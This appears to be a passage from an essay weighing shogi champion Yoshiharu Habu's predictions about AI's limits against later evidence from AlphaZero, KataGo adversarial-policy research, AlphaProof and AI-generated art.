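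Habu was taking risks with his own king by then. In the first game of the Meijin title match in April 2018, again against Sato, he moved his king to 3-8 when he could have dropped a captured silver general beside it as a guard. He said afterwards that a player weighing the risk would normally think the move impossible. The program scoring the game for viewers had him at −660 before the move and +580 after it, on a scale where about 2,000 means a probable win. He won the game. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's shogi games for another eight months. Habu may have seen some of them privately, but he is not known to have connected the move with AlphaZero.

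## How Habu's view of the limits of machines changed

Habu never thought that machines would stay weaker than people at shogi. In the 1996 survey he answered 2015, though accounts differ on whether the question was when a computer would beat a professional or when one would beat Habu himself. His prediction was two years late if the question was about a professional, and about right if it was about him. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)*, a paper from October 2015, judged the top programs equal to the top human players, but Habu never played a public match against one, so his prediction can't be checked exactly.

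Habu's estimates of shogi programs were sober. In March 2007 Bonanza, then the computer champion, played Akira Watanabe, who held the Ryuo title. Watanabe won, but the game was close enough that he could have lost, according to a column on the Japan Society of Applied Physics website. According to second-hand reports, Habu wrote in the Nihon Keizai Shimbun days later that Bonanza played at the level of a 2-dan in the shoreikai, the training school for future professionals. That is two grades below 4-dan, where professionals start. In 2008 lecture slides, Hoki rated shogi programs a little above amateur 5-dan, which is not far from Habu's view. In April 2014, after programs had won four games out of five against professionals, Habu told the Asahi Shimbun that they seemed extraordinarily strong.

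Ponanza had already beaten the Meijin when the moderator of the Keidanren meeting in July 2017 asked Habu what AI still could not do. Anzai, a cognitive scientist who also took part, kept adding that he could not rule anything out permanently. Habu gave bolder answers, some of them specific enough to test.

### Creative moves that score badly at first

Habu first granted that machines have a kind of creativity different from that of humans. A program can vary its play by choosing at random, he said, but random choice alone will not produce a groundbreaking idea. Creative moves get a low score at first, perhaps −300 or −500, so the program drops them, although in real games the score very often stays negative for ten or twenty moves before it turns positive. He concluded that AI could not have creativity in that sense.

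The argument depends on two premises, that a creative move scores badly when a player first makes it and that a program chooses by that first score. Suppose a player can either sacrifice a silver general or make a quiet move that keeps the score at 0 throughout. The evaluation function scores the position after the sacrifice at −300. With best play by both sides, the score stays near −300 for ten moves and reaches +200 on the twelfth.

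A search that stops after six moves compares −300 with 0 and plays the quiet move, as Habu said it would, but a search that reaches twelve moves compares +200 with 0 and plays the sacrifice. Both searches use the same evaluation function, which gives −300 for the position straight after the sacrifice. The second premise is therefore false, because a program chooses by the scores at the ends of the lines it examines, and the deeper search doesn't use the −300 in its comparison.

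Searching that far ahead takes a lot of computation, however. With 80 legal moves in each position, an alpha-beta search that cuts only provably irrelevant moves must score at least about 2 × 80⁶ positions, or half a trillion, to look twelve moves ahead. At Elmo's speed of 25 million positions a second, that takes nearly six hours. Programs reach such depths within minutes because they also cut short the lines that look bad, such as one that stays at −300 for ten moves. Habu therefore identified a real weakness, though it is one of degree. His own king move against Sato in April 2018 may be an example, since the score from the program evaluating the game for viewers shifted in his favour only after he had played it.

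An evaluation learned from final results also undermines the first premise. Shogi programmers often convert a score s into a winning chance with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s/600)), which makes −300 a 38% chance and +200 a 58% chance. Suppose a program like AlphaZero has played through many positions like the one after the sacrifice, and the side without the silver won 58 of every 100 and lost 42. Training pulls the network's forecast towards the average result, 0.58 − 0.42 = +0.16. The network now rates the sacrifice as good without searching twelve moves ahead. The missing silver lowers the rating only to the extent that players without a silver went on to lose.

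This works only if the program has tried such sacrifices during training, and a network that initially rates them poorly will seldom try them. That is one reason DeepMind added random noise to the choice of moves in self-play. Habu was right that randomness is not enough. It makes the program try such moves occasionally, but the program learns which ones to repeat from the results of the games.

AlphaZero did learn to play this way, at least in chess. According to Silver and colleagues, it sacrificed material early for gains that came only much later. In their 2018 announcement, they also quote Lee Sedol, who had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities. Its 37th move in the second game changed his mind, and he said, "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

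Habu's conclusion would hold if a move counted as creative only when the player who found it had to overcome a bad first impression, but that definition would exclude many of Habu's own moves along with AlphaZero's sacrifices. AlphaZero's network rated the sacrifices highly from the start, and Habu says in *Yoshiharu Habu and the A.I. Generation* that when he can't work out the right move, he relies on a feeling, based on experience, that a move is probably good.

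### Moves without a plan

Habu also claimed at the Keidanren meeting that shogi programs do not think in sequences over time. He said they pick whatever seems right at each moment, so to people their play lacks consistency, direction and strategy. He expected this to keep feeling wrong to people.

This is a largely correct description of how the machinery works, and it applies to AlphaZero too. The program runs a new search after each reply and doesn't have to follow the line it rated best a move earlier. Its network receives recent positions but no record of why the earlier moves were played.

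A program can still play consistently without storing a plan. If its evaluation steadily favours positions in which the opponent's pieces have little room, each new search will tend to pick a move that takes away a bit more room, and twenty such moves in a row will look like a strategy. Matthew Sadler, a chess grandmaster who analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games with Natasha Regan, told DeepMind that the program played from its first move with a "very human sense of consistent purpose" and imposed its style on a wide range of openings. Traditional chess programs, he said, can drift when a position offers nothing concrete to calculate. Habu's complaint was similar, and the shogi programs he knew in 2017 were of the traditional type.

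Habu was talking about how games look to an expert, so another expert's impression is the right sort of evidence. Sadler's impression is weakened as evidence because he was about to publish a book on AlphaZero, DeepMind chose the quotation, and the games were chess. Nobody seems to have made a comparable study of AlphaZero's shogi. Sadler's finding is enough to refute the claim that machines in general play without visible purpose, but Habu may still have been right about the software on his own computer.

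### Unfamiliar things and silly mascots

In 2017, the difference between people and AI that struck Habu most was that AI could not learn and infer at the same time. A person who has never seen a drone can learn what one is by seeing only a few. AI can recognise drones if it has trained on them, he said, but it cannot identify something that was not in its data. Society is full of unfamiliar things, so he doubted that people should depend on AI completely.

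This was fair at the time. AlphaZero learned only during training and played every match with fixed weights. Silver and colleagues praised AlphaZero but conceded that AI systems often failed when their task changed slightly.

By 2025 the claim was true only in a narrow sense. Most language models still do not change their weights during use, but they can work from examples in the conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. A user can show a model a few photographs of an unfamiliar gadget, give the gadget an invented name, and ask whether it appears in another picture. This is the same kind of task as Habu's drone example, and current models can usually do it.

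DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose method descends from AlphaZero, does change its weights while it works on a question. When it gets stuck on a hard problem, it generates many variants, attempts them, and trains on the proofs it finds before returning to the original (Hubert et al., *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). This learning can take days, where a person would need a few glances at a drone.

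Habu was surest that AI could not create *yuru-kyara*, the endearingly amateurish mascots of Japanese towns and companies. He gave the example of Funassyi, a hyperactive pear. He said AI could write music like Bach's or paint like Rembrandt, but it could absolutely never make something so slapdash that nobody can tell whether it means anything.

AI has since made many such pictures. In early 2025, a craze known as "Italian brainrot" filled social media with AI-generated characters, including a shark in trainers and a ballerina with a cappuccino cup for a head. People wrote the prompts, made up the mock-Italian names and chose which pictures to share, so a defender of Habu could argue that the joke was theirs. But Habu had said that AI could not make such a thing at all. A program that can learn to write like Bach by studying his music can also learn from silly pictures.

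Habu expected more of AI in science. He thought it might produce Nobel-class work if it studied enough Nobel-winning research. Anzai had just repeated a remark by the Nobel laureate Susumu Tonegawa that AI could win the prize once it wanted to. Habu's forecast has held up better than his view of mascots, though not in the way he described. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from shapes that experimenters had already determined, rather than from past prizewinners' papers. In May 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 1969 method it improved on. AI has since produced much bigger results in mathematics.

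### Strong, but not absolutely correct

In the October 2018 documentary, Habu said that shogi programs were not "absolutely correct", citing how quickly each year's version became obsolete.

The inference is sound but limited. A program that played perfectly could not lose from a position that perfect play would hold, so regular defeats by a successor show that it makes mistakes. But those mistakes may be too small for a person to notice. Habu hinted that people might still contribute something. He said that a rook move Masayuki Toyoshima played against him that summer did not feel like an idea that could have come from software. But he was describing the move's style, and did not claim that a program would have misjudged it.

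The stronger evidence comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a freely available program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games when KataGo was searching deeply enough to be superhuman. It won by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by playing Go well. In its most effective attack, it lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the group as safe until it was too late to save it.

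People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help during play and won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo. A professional who lost a huge group that way would watch for the trick in the next game, but the bot could not learn from a loss because its weights stayed the same from one game to the next. Habu's remark about learning and inferring at once applies to this difference.

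Self-play probably left the gap because a program training against itself mostly encounters positions its own style of play produces. If neither side ever tries to surround a ring, the network gets little training in evaluating one. More search helped but did not remove the problem.

In a later study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs: adding positions with the ring pattern to KataGo's training, training the program through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing its convolutional network with a transformer, the design used in language models. Some repairs stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

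Go programs contain errors that a person can deliberately exploit, so Habu's sentence is true of them in a stronger sense than he needed for his argument. There is no known equivalent study of a leading shogi program. The result may not apply to shogi, where drops make play more aggressive and nothing closely resembles a slowly encircled ring of stones.

### What he said from 2019 onwards

In his interview with Business Insider Japan, apparently from mid-2019, Habu said that until a few years earlier he had treated software as a calculator for checking forced mates. He now consulted its assessments of positions that interested him, and said he would be a fool not to. But he regarded the figures as "probabilistic" and "not absolute". He said that following more than a dozen of a program's suggestions in a row had quite often ended badly.

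The formula for converting scores into winning chances illustrates the first point, since a player at +200 should still expect to lose about four times in ten. Following a dozen suggestions creates a slightly different problem. In his January 2022 conversation with Habu, Sota Fujii said that a score measures how easy a position is for the AI to win, which may not be how easy it is for a person. A player who follows the program into a sharp position and then has to continue alone may discover that the advantage depended on moves only the program would have found.

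In 2017 Habu had said that software picks the best move for each position while people think in sequences. The interview article presents this as the common view, then reports, in paraphrase, that he found the software increasingly humanlike. This is the closest he came to a retraction, and he did not say what had made the software more humanlike. Elsewhere in the interview he attributed the recent progress of shogi software partly to techniques borrowed from programs for other board games, but he named none of them and did not credit AlphaZero. The JSAP column had already called Bonanza oddly human for a computer in 2007.

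If Habu had retracted his complaint that AI chooses moment by moment, he made it again in 2022, talking to Fujii three years after Sadler's remark about chess. But he now also described the habit as a strength, because a program that judges each position afresh is not bound by its earlier decisions. He also allowed that AI might be close to correct on an absolute scale, which is more favorable than anything in the documentary. He still saw a gap between the score and the experience of playing. People dislike being in check, and a player with an 80% chance of winning on the screen may feel that the game is much closer. One second-best move can cut a 90% chance to 5% or zero.

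In his April 2026 article for Recruit Shingaku Soken, Habu wrote that however far AI advances, there will always be unexplored territory that existing knowledge cannot cross. He was writing about how people might prepare themselves for such territory, rather than restating the earlier claim about drones in a more general form. In 2017 he described AI going wrong when it met something outside its data, while his 2026 example is a professional who has prepared with AI and goes wrong when the opponent plays something outside that preparation. He is also hopeful about AI as a teacher, and thinks some people might use it to learn in half a year what once took five years.

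The lack of a consistent plan is the only limit from 2017 that Habu is on record as repeating. No later statement by him is known on the −300 argument, on learning and inferring at once, or on the mascots, so it is unclear whether he gave up those views or was no longer asked about them. His one published comment on AlphaZero, about its king, does not mention any of them.
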